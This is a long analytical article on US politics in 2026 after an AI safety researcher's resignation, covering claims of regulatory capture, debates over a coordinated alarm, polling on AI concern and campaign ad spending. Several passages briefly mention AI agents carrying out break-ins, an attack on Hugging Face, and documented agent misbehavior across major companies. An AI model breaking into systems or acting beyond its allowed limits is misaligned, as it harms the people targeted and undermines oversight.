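Erickson worried about an approval process "keyed to model size," which he thought Anthropic could get through but startups could not. But a threshold based on size would normally exempt small models, and few startups can afford to train one of the largest. Anthropic had said in February that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. A size threshold would hurt the rare company that has raised enough money to challenge the leaders, because it would take on the cost of regulation just as it got close to them.

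Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel." His suspicion was reasonable, since antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. However, companies that hold back their own products can be overtaken by rivals, so the agreement would protect them only if the government forced those rivals to slow down too. An antitrust exemption combined with a compulsory limit for everyone else would be much better evidence of regulatory capture than a request for auditors.

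The commentators' strongest argument concerned open models. Because a kill switch would not work on downloaded copies, a strict shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on such models. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reported critics' warnings that the safety push would sideline American companies that favor more open models. Erickson named Meta as the company with the most to lose. But Meta is also enormous, so some large companies would gain at the expense of another, and smaller developers of open models would be hurt too.

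This does not show why anyone proposed the rule. A model that nobody can recall is harder to control if it turns out to be dangerous, so someone who cared only about safety would also want strict rules for it. The two motives can coincide, as in Coulter's tobacco example. Philip Morris lobbied for a law restricting cigarette marketing, which made it harder for newcomers to challenge its 50% market share, but the law could still have been good for public health.

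Some conservatives preferred liability to regulation. *The Hammurabi solution to AI* (Carroll, 2026) proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Strom also thought liability would curb recklessness better than regulation would. Liability needs no new agency for the industry to influence, and its cost to a company rises with the damage done. But it would not necessarily favor small companies, since one large judgment could bankrupt a startup. It also works poorly for the disasters Coxon had in mind, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

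### Who would pay the evaluators

Sacks said that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Erickson wanted someone in Congress to ask who had hired "the man wearing the badge." Strom made the charge in the title of *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (2026).

METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI in August, which answers the crudest version of the charge. But an unpaid evaluator can still lack independence if it depends on donors who have also invested in AI companies, or employs people who hope to work at one.

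METR corrected OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence that it will embarrass a company that gives it access. That does not answer Sacks, because an evaluator biased toward Anthropic might enjoy embarrassing OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. But METR did say it had documented misbehavior by agents from all the major companies. A thorough and damaging report on Anthropic would be the most convincing reply to him.

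California's experts later suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. If the government also paid the evaluators from a fee on all AI companies, they would not depend directly on the companies or the donors. Conservatives who distrust METR have a good reason to support that arrangement, although it would give the government a larger role.

### Why part of the industry paid to defeat regulation

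Much of the AI industry's political money went to stopping regulation, which is odd if regulation benefits the largest AI companies. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, got much of its early money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. If the simple version of the capture argument were right, Brockman should have been funding supporters of regulation.

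Stigler's theory can accommodate this if each company has its own interests. Investors who own shares in many young companies gain little from rules that favor Anthropic, which can afford audits and markets itself as the careful choice. OpenAI had reasons both to support and to oppose stricter rules, and its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to be pulling in different directions. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman's network wanted a national framework that could override stricter state laws, so they were not simply defending free competition either. A weak federal law written to suit the industry would also be regulatory capture.

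But a theory that can explain company spending both for and against regulation does not help much in judging any one company's motives. The conservative commentators mostly applied it to supporters of regulation. Sacks is an investor too, and by the same reasoning his opposition to regulation would deserve as much suspicion as Amodei's support for it.

The evidence against Hemingway's political version is stronger. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Strom himself reproduced a post by the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin about a new project, led by the former Obama aide Jay Carney, to "rebuild bonds" between AI leaders and Democrats who wanted new rules. The need for such a project suggests that the two groups were not already close allies.

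On balance, the evidence suggests that some of the rules could protect the leading companies and that the companies surely knew it. It is much less clear whether this was their main reason for asking for them. Erickson mentioned a CNBC report that Anthropic's stock market filing would list the backlash against AI as a business risk. If frightening the public also drove off investors and customers, it would be an expensive way to get a regulatory advantage.

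### "Just do it"

Hemingway also said that Amodei runs an AI company, so "if he really believes these things, he has complete control." The host, Shannon Bream, recognized this as Sacks's argument and summed it up as "Just do it, you run the company, do it."

The usual answer is that if one company halts, its rivals will keep developing AI. If the leading company stops for a year and the next one is two months behind, the world reaches the same level of AI only about two months later than it otherwise would, and the company that was worried enough to stop loses its lead. A joint halt would delay that level of AI by the full year.

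The example also shows when the retort is a good one. The further ahead the leader is, the more time it can gain by stopping alone. Rivals that are mostly copying its methods or racing to match its releases may slow down too. A worried company can also cancel a particularly dangerous experiment without waiting for anyone. Every company in the race can use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, and Coxon had left the industry partly because he did not accept it.

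Amodei's critics could fairly say that he should have offered more than evaluators, but that does not mean he was lying about the danger. A person can sincerely want a treaty to reduce missiles and still refuse to scrap his own country's first.

Sacks told worried companies to slow down by themselves, but on Laura Ingraham's Fox News program on 16 September he warned against handing "the whole ball game to China." The Patriot Post's *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026) quotes his explanation that "we don't have trust and we can't verify." If he was right about China, a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI should have alarmed him. He probably meant the dare to expose their motives, and did not expect or want them to accept it.

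### The case for a coordinated operation

The claim that somebody planned the alarm starts from Coxon's sudden fame. Strom pointed out that Coxon had hardly any followers on X and had rarely used his account. Altman and other executives had already said most of what Coxon said, but their warnings had attracted only modest interest. The Wall Street Journal published its story before Coxon posted, 18 minutes before by Erickson's count.

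Strom argued in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) that Democrats already had bills ready to address the very threat Coxon described. Thorne thought this fit a familiar pattern, in which what she called waves of hysteria arrive with activist organizations, websites and legislation already in place.

Lyman, writing in The Federalist, suspected that "the talking points went out" because Barack Obama, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg, Hakeem Jeffries and Ro Khanna had all begun to warn about AI within days of one another. She argued that politicians rarely agree so fast, even within a party. She also quoted Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, who had warned that Democrats could seize the issue if his party ceded it, and the Democratic strategist Morris Katz, who said openly that the issue would win seats.

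Conservative commentators also pointed to the timing. Stone (2026), in *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms*, compared the alarm to an October surprise that had come in September, and suggested that Democrats hoped it would get young voters to the polls. The Patriot Post's Douglas Andrews noted that Harris had recently insisted the United States must remain the global leader on AI, but now wanted to slow its development. By 16 September the idea had spread beyond opinion columns. Fox News Radio, in Mikan's *AI 'Doomerism', Big Tech Regulation, & The Battle For The Senate* (2026), introduced an interview by referring to a "sudden, coordinated push" for regulation as an established fact.

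### A plan or a common reaction

The burst of similar statements in the same week could have come from a plan or from many people reacting to the same event, so it cannot settle whether the alarm was manufactured. Better evidence of a plan would be a memo or draft speech about Coxon dated before 8 September, proof that politicians knew of the resignation in advance, or payments to the accounts that spread his posts. A distinctive phrase or a single bill shared by people who usually disagree would also suggest a plan. If people were reacting to the event, their statements should refer to it, differ according to each speaker's interests, and come from people outside the Democratic Party as well as within it.

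None of the commentators produced a memo, and Strom conceded that although the circumstantial evidence was plentiful, "there is no direct proof."

The Journal's early story is good evidence that Coxon, or someone helping him, prepared the announcement, because the newspaper must have known about the resignation beforehand. People who resign in protest often do this because they want others to notice. The early story does not show that Anthropic staged the resignation, and Coxon had accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

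Erickson's other evidence is weaker. He alleged that the people who first amplified Coxon ran groups with funding linked to an Anthropic investor. Even if that is correct, groups that campaign on AI safety would promote a resignation over AI safety whoever funded them. He also cited a sample in which 76% of the accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign. Most of X's users live outside the United States, so one would expect about that share for a post that spread internationally.

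The bills also have a simpler explanation. Bernie Sanders had been demanding a pause since August, and Congress had been hearing about break-ins by AI agents since July, so a senator's staff did not need advance notice of a resignation to be working on a bill. Axios had reported on 2 August that AI executives were already flooding Washington with competing plans for superintelligence and disagreed about whether it was safer to spread powerful AI widely or to contain it. Millard (2026) later wrote similarly in the Washington Examiner article *Congress and bureaucrats try to catch up AI, with predictable results* that the calls for regulation followed months of disclosures about how models had behaved in testing.

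Lyman's own examples are evidence against shared talking points. The Democrats she listed had called for measures as different as a ban on self-improving AI, a treaty and a kill switch. Lyman granted that "the wording may vary," but talking points are mainly meant to keep the wording the same. The Democrats shared only the message that AI is dangerous and the government should act, which politicians could easily have reached on their own after a week of similar headlines.

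Party leaders did talk to each other. According to a post that Strom reproduced, citing The New York Times, Jeffries explicitly mentioned the Anthropic resignation in a question to Obama at their fundraiser on Thursday, 10 September. This was ordinary political coordination, and it probably influenced what Democrats said the following week. But Jeffries asked the question two days after Coxon's post and because of it, and he would probably not have needed to ask how to respond if he had helped plan the alarm.

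Consultants advised Democratic House candidates to avoid the AI debate, which is hard to explain if the party had planned to campaign on it. The reaction was also bipartisan, with Republican Mike Rogers calling for a slowdown within a week of Coxon's post.

The theory that the alarm was planned also conflicts with the theory of regulatory capture. According to Strom, Democrats were proposing to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who pursued it. Anthropic and OpenAI had no obvious reason to arrange a panic that led to such proposals.

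No one has fully explained why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. The summer's break-ins and Evan Hubinger's quick public agreement probably helped. Luck must also have played a part, because a few social media posts get enormous audiences while thousands of similar ones get almost none. The warning's success will look suspicious to anyone who considers only this resignation and ignores the earlier ones that got no attention.

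By Lyman's test, the conservative commentators also appear coordinated. Sacks called the alarm a "psyop," Hemingway a "massive op" and Lyman an "op," all within five days. Trump compared it to global warming a day after Miranda Devine's *Obama and the Dems are suspiciously sounding the ‘AI apocalypse’ alarm* (2026) did the same in the New York Post. Strom and Stone both brought up COVID. The most likely explanation is that conservatives read one another and were responding to the same news, as were the Democrats.

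### Y2K, climate and COVID

Strom wrote on 15 September that the general pattern is for people in power to stoke fear, take control of the story, expand the government and hand out money and influence to the right people. The next day he compared the AI alarm to earlier ones over climate change, COVID and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Thorne's longer list also included nuclear energy, "systemic racism" and data centers.

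The strongest version of this argument is that if experts and politicians have repeatedly exaggerated dangers and gained power by doing so, the public should discount their next warning, especially when the proposed remedy is urgent and gives them more control. This rule is sensible within limits, since fear makes people less careful about the details of a law and emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

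Of these examples, Y2K best supports Strom's argument, because countries that spent little on preparations also had few problems. But programmers had fixed many real faults beforehand, so the quiet New Year did not prove that the warnings were baseless. COVID was a real danger that killed more than a million Americans, though people can reasonably argue that governments overreacted to it. Strom himself wrote that some of the dangers of AI, as with COVID, were not "fake." He thought the chance of AI killing everyone was vanishingly small, and worried more about deliberate misuse and a financial crash.

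The lists also leave out warnings that governments ignored for too long, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline. Politicians have a reason to exploit an alarm whether it is true or false, so their exploiting it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Judging the danger requires looking at the evidence on AI itself, and most of these columns included very little discussion of it.

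Victor Davis Hanson applied the same kind of reasoning to treaties in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026). He wrote that Democrats had seized on the alarm "almost on cue", and he mocked their demands for international agreements, listing failures from the League of Nations to the Munich Agreement. Most of his examples did not try to limit a technology. One that did, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, restrained battleship building for more than a decade before Japan abandoned it. He did not mention the Cold War limits on missiles, which were the model Amodei had in mind.

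### Conservatives who disagreed

Several of those who called the alarm an operation were worried about AI themselves and objected mainly to the people raising the alarm. Hemingway said that she was concerned and that it was "totally legitimate to be concerned." Strom wrote in his first column that the warnings of Coxon and others "are not idle" and that neither he nor anyone else knew whether AI threatened human existence.

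Other conservatives rejected more of the argument. The radio host Hugh Hewitt dismissed talk of an apocalypse, but in *Spare us the AI apocalypse rhetoric. Let Congress decide what comes next* (Hewitt, 2026), he wanted Congress to lead on regulation instead of the companies' chief executives. Carroll's proposal for strict liability, made on the same day as Trump's posts, would also have imposed a serious legal burden on the companies.

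The gloomiest dissent, published in October, was Laffin's (2026) *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, which argued that regulating AI takes a shared morality that the country no longer has. He thought the realistic course was to beat China and pray that the catastrophes would be small. His conclusion was close to Trump's policy, but he reached it by expecting the disasters that Trump had dismissed.

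Some conservative journalism reported the warnings without suggesting a plot. A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, The American Conservative ran Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026), which summarized the essay and quoted its warning about more capable swarms of agents. Five days later the same magazine published Coulter's piece. The conservative press never settled on a single position, so general statements about what "the right" thought of AI can be misleading.

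### Distrust of the companies on the left

Many critics on the left also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to write their own rules. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but urged readers not to leave the solution to those two companies.

Academic researchers had been studying regulatory capture for some time. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, accept that companies have a legitimate role in policymaking and use the term “capture” only when industry puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Proposing a rule, as Amodei did, would not by itself be capture under that definition. In May 2026, four months before the alarm, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, blamed governments for complicity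 as well as companies for interference.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to reduce the power of technology companies, rejects both "passive alarm" and "heedless celebration" of AI. It treats AI as a question of who holds power over workers and the public. In this view, talk of superintelligence can flatter the companies by making their products sound unstoppable. The institute also objects to the claim that AI regulation is an enemy of innovation. Coulter made roughly that argument when she credited Silicon Valley's inventions to a lack of rules.

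Noah and Erickson shared much the same distrust of the companies but reached opposite conclusions. Erickson feared that any new agency would take its experts from nonprofits with the same donors as the AI safety movement, and he preferred to rely on liability. Noah wanted the government to regulate without letting the companies design the system. His approach required the government to find experts on frontier models who were independent of the companies, but in 2026 most of the leading experts worked for them.

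## What voters said about AI in polls

Most Americans were uneasy about AI long before the alarm of September 2026. The best long-term record comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization that has asked people since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited, according to results published in August (Pew Research Center, 2026). The poll surveyed 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, according to the published questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026).

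The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, which probably explains the rise. By the time candidates took up AI, public concern had been at about the same level for three years.

On 16 and 17 September, Pew published two more analyses of its June polling. One reported that Democrats had become more worried about AI than Republicans. The other, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), covered 37 countries. According to Colvin, about seven in ten American adults expected AI to cause job losses in the United States over the next 20 years, up seven points since 2024. The polling preceded the July attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it cannot show how either event affected public opinion.

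Other pollsters had similar results on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, found that seven in ten people said AI would cut jobs. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and the polling company YouGov, a majority also said this.

The polls were much less consistent about young people. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs, while CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. The surveys did not clearly show that young people were the most worried, though conservative commentators had suggested that Democrats were using the issue to get young voters to the polls.

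### When the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, the figures were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), which counts independents with the party they lean toward. By June 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

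Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, according to a May article in The Washington Times (2026) about the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. By 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI is an obvious explanation for the difference, and the newspaper made that connection. It also wrote that Democrats had almost no favorable view of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% figure.

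Trump can account for only part of the change. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Joe Biden was president, then rose only five more points by 2025. The decline in concern among Republicans fits the explanation better, since many of them would worry less about a technology once their own president was promoting it.

The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

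### Before and after 8 September

Ideally, a pollster would measure the effect of the September warnings by asking similar people the same question just before and just after them. The closest available comparison on AI uses two polling organizations that asked almost the same question, whether AI was advancing too fast.

In late July, 63% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, 24% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The one-point difference between the polls in the share saying "too fast" is within AP-NORC's 2.9-point margin of error.

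The two polls are not perfectly comparable, because about 11% of YouGov's respondents gave none of the three answers, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one. Among respondents who picked an answer, the "too fast" share was about 71% in July and 65% in September. This makes a large rise unlikely, but it isn't evidence of a fall, because the two organizations recruit people differently.

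Earlier polls also suggest that most people already thought AI was moving too fast. In January, 59% of people in a Fox News poll said so, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a May poll of 1,549 adult citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 71% did, a higher share than in the AP-NORC poll taken after the warnings.

The national figure hides a change within the parties.

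| Share who said AI was advancing too fast | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, late July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The early summer figures come from YouGov (2026) and the September figures from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Most of the change among Republicans had happened by the end of July, before Trump called the fears a hoax. Democrats changed later, while Trump was attacking the warnings and Democratic leaders were repeating them. Each party makes up only part of a sample, so its figure could easily be off by five points or more. The polls are therefore only suggestive evidence of a rise among Democrats between July and September.

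Some people who already worried about AI may also have started to worry more. YouGov polled Americans again from 18 to 21 September and reported that concerns were "rising quickly." In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A question about pace would not detect such a change, because a person could think AI was moving too fast in both July and September but be far more frightened by September.

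Quinnipiac did ask one identical question before and after the warnings, about which party voters wanted to control the House. In the poll it released on 10 September, Democrats led by 49% to 38%. On 29 September they led by 51% to 39%, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This one-point increase in their lead is not evidence that the warnings changed many votes.

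The evidence suggests that attention rose sharply, that Democrats took the danger more seriously by a smaller margin, and that the overall share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast changed little. Conservatives who called the alarm manufactured could cite this as partial support, since the warnings seem to have persuaded few new people. But politicians who responded to the warnings were responding to a worry that most of the public already had.

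### Which party voters trusted

Polls differed sharply on whether AI helped either party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 15 September 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue, the party's only good result in that poll. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. An AP-NORC poll taken at about the same time as Quinnipiac's had the parties almost level, with 23% trusting Democrats more and 21% Republicans.

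Much of the difference between the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results comes from the answers each poll offered. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Nearly two in ten others said they trusted both equally. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, as 13% did. Many people who would have told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party probably named one to Quinnipiac.

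Democrats led by 13 points on AI in Quinnipiac's poll, almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House. Voters without strong views on AI policy may have named the party they already preferred. In the poll, 16% of voters gave no opinion on AI, the most for any issue, compared with 4% on the economy. The parties had been almost level in NBC's March poll.

AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. Those who disapproved would not necessarily vote for Democrats. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that Trump was letting AI companies "do whatever they want," but she did not expect the Democrats to do better.

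### Concern and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate, as opposed to what they think about it. Someone may be sure that AI is advancing too fast and still vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters measure salience by asking people how important various issues are to their vote, or which issue matters most.

AI was a secondary issue when pollsters asked voters what mattered to their vote. In results reported on 8 October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). The economy, health care and the war in Iran led Gallup's list at the end of the month (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). AP-NORC respondents put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to an article published the day before the vote (EconoTimes,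 *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

Alex Bores said in mid-September that the salience of AI had "climbed dramatically." As a founder of Who Decides, he had an interest in saying so, but he may have been right. AI could have become far more important to voters since the summer and still have mattered much less to them than their rent.

Rankings like these may also understate AI's influence, because some worries about AI are economic. A voter who fears losing a job to AI, or blames a data center for a high electricity bill, may tell a pollster that the economy is the most important issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. If he had to pick one issue, he could reasonably choose either AI or the economy.

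An issue can also decide a close race without ranking near the top of voters' concerns. Michigan's 2024 Senate election would have gone the other way if roughly 9,500 voters had switched sides, and a poll of one or two thousand people could not detect a group that small. AI's low ranking is therefore good evidence that it did not drive the national vote, but weak evidence about whether it decided any single close race.

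The consultants who told Democratic House candidates to avoid AI could accept the polls showing that most voters wanted stricter rules and still doubt that many would change their vote to get them.

### How the wording changed the answers

Support for doing something about AI ranged from about half to about 80%, depending on what the pollster asked.

| What the question was about | Poll | Result |
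|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, September | About 80% called it extremely or very important |
| An AI data center in one's own community | Poll reported by EconoTimes, November | 72% opposed |
| Candidates who support stricter AI guardrails | Quinnipiac, September | 71% preferred them |
| The pace of AI | AP-NORC, September | 64% said too fast |
| AI in daily life | Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited |

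Keeping AI under human control was the most popular goal in the AP-NORC poll, but it was also the easiest to support, because hardly anyone wants AI to escape control and the question did not mention what people might have to give up to prevent it. Respondents could also call every goal on the list important. About half said promoting technological innovation was important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, so some must have wanted both strict control and fast innovation, though a law might force them to choose between the two.

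"Guardrails" is also an easy word to support, and even Trump used it. It suggests limits that still let AI development continue. "Regulation" makes people think of the government, which can change their answer, because voters can want rules but doubt that Washington is able to write them. In the Fox News poll, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023.

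None of the results in the table measures support for a pause. People who say AI is moving too fast could want a slowdown, a pause, or just more time for schools and employers to adjust. Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed could cite the 64% as a sign that voters shared their worry, but not as evidence that a majority wanted to halt the training of frontier models. The 64% is better evidence of support for a slowdown, but a poll question about a slowdown would normally have to mention China or the economy, and some supporters would change their minds when they heard the drawbacks.

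The 72% figure measures opposition to a data center in the respondent's own community. Support for a national moratorium is probably lower, because many people who would fight a nearby project might accept one in another state. The local opposition helps explain why candidates found data centers an easier subject than frontier AI. It was at least as common as worry about the pace of the technology, and a governor or town council can stop a data center from being built.

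The choice of answers offered can also affect a poll's results. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% said that higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. The two answers about electricity drew 53% together. Job losses might have been the top concern if the poll had offered two answers about them and only one about electricity.

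Polls by groups with a stake in the result need careful reading. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, polled people in June about letting government experts test advanced models before release. Before respondents gave their opinion, the question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and said the government was already working with the companies on such tests (AIPI 2026). That description was accurate, but people who have just heard about bioweapons are likely to favor a test, and it is easy to approve of something already under way. The Alliance for a Better Future's finding of 77% support for a pro-safeguards candidate came from a similarly loaded question. Quinnipiac's 71% is better evidence because Quinnipiac does not campaign on AI, and it suggests that the Alliance was roughly right about which way voters leaned.

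### Agreement and division between the parties

Politicians and reporters often described AI as an issue that did not divide the parties. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, in which worry about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year.

There is good evidence that Democrats and Republicans agreed on some goals. In AP-NORC's late September poll, they were about equally likely to want the government to make human control of AI and protecting workers high priorities. More than half of Republicans also said that AI was developing too fast. In Vanderbilt's earlier polling, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor regulation.

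In Quinnipiac's polling, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who favored stricter AI guardrails and 39% wanted a Republican House, so at least 10% must have wanted both. That is at least a quarter of those who wanted a Republican House, and the true share was probably much higher. When Republican candidates such as Rogers asked for safeguards, many of their own voters agreed with them.

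The agreement weakened when pollsters asked about competing priorities. Republicans more often stressed economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats more often stressed environmental harm. Congress would have to settle these trade-offs in an AI law. The parties also differed by 24 points on whether the risks were very serious. That belief probably affects how important AI is to voters more than support for some rules does.

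Republicans and Democrats also differed on whom they trusted to regulate AI. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Trump had been back in office for two months, and many people were probably judging his administration rather than American regulation in general. If so, these numbers could change with the next president.

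By late September, opinion on AI had split along party lines, although majorities in both parties still wanted limits. The divide was new enough that a candidate could cross it. In AP-NORC's polling, only about half of the people in each party said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each said neither would.

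## AI in campaign advertising and spending from September to election day

During the general election, campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers. By 11 October they had also spent at least $137 million on ads made with AI, whatever the subject. Known spending on ads about rules for AI was tiny by comparison, although Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay had made those rules national news in September.

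### Data centers on the air

From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact cited in NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Mentions rose from 62 in June to about 164 in August.

The total in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) comes from the same firm. Even if it includes all of the earlier $45 million, about $128 million must have been added in September and October, though the later total also covers state legislative races. The increase is weak evidence that the September warnings had any effect, since campaigns usually spend heavily in the last two months.

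Through August the parties had spent almost the same amount, about $22 million for Republicans and $21 million for Democrats. In the general election Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million. Outside Georgia, however, Democrats were already well ahead before Coxon resigned. More than half of the early Republican money went to Georgia, where ads in the governor's race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones over data centers. Jones lost the Republican runoff in June.

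These totals also overstate how much voters heard about data centers, because a single mention can be enough for an ad to count. One ad for David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor of Wisconsin, promised lower costs, affordable housing, and relief from the energy bills that data centers cause. In early September, MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) put AdImpact's total for television ads related to data centers at only $7.6 million, presumably under a narrower definition.

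More than half of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. Supporters of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Husted had championed data centers as lieutenant governor, but later introduced a bill to protect customers from the higher electric rates they can cause. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned in an internal memo that data centers were a "sleeper issue." AdImpact found no ad that made an overtly positive case for data centers.

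Republicans who advertised on the subject often made the same complaint about cost. Byron Donalds, the nominee for governor of Florida, promised in an ad that cost more than $2.5 million to air to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates." Leading the Future had funded a PAC supporting Donalds, so industry money was helping a candidate who campaigned against the effect of data centers on utility bills. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer was to allow data centers as long as they pay for their own energy. That policy would put no limits on AI models, so Leading the Future may not have minded Donalds's message.

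*The AI Election* (2026), a count by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, found ads on what the group calls "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor. The ads came from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns. Some warned of AI's dangers, promised to protect children or linked AI to denials of health coverage. However, the group searched for terms such as "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," and its published list does not include "artificial intelligence." The count could therefore include surveillance ads unrelated to AI and miss ads about superintelligence.

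In New York's 17th district, Cait Conley did not directly mention AI when she promised in September to ban data centers. Tech Oversight singles out one of her ads, which attacks the Republican incumbent, Mike Lawler, over affordability, and lists it with ads that blame Big Tech and data centers for the cost of living.

Conley's emphasis was typical of that fall. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), a release from a university group that tracks political ads, listed the cost of living and taxes as the top issues in federal races in mid-October. By the end of the month, total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $173 million for data center ads was about 2.5% of that total.

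Alhambra, California, and Emporia, Kansas, had data center bans on the 3 November ballot, though Emporia's was under a court stay. Ohio's Supreme Court ordered a special election on a third ban, in Trenton, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Such votes are better evidence of opinion on data centers than candidate races because voters are answering only one question, though that question is only about building in one town.

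### The $4 million House purchase

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants AI regulated, tried a message about AI rules instead. On 29 October, Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reported that it was spending $4 million on ads against four Republican incumbents in swing districts:

- Derrick Van Orden, Wisconsin's 3rd district
- Juan Ciscomani, Arizona's 6th
- Rob Bresnahan, Pennsylvania's 8th
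- Tom Barrett, Michigan's 7th

The ads attacked all four for voting in 2025 to block state AI regulations. This was accurate, but the ads omitted that the ban was part of a large budget bill and that the Senate removed it, so no state lost any power because of their votes.

The group chose this message because of polls it commissioned from Workbench Strategy. Voters in the four districts were more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about data center controversies. They also trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. Majorities said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote.

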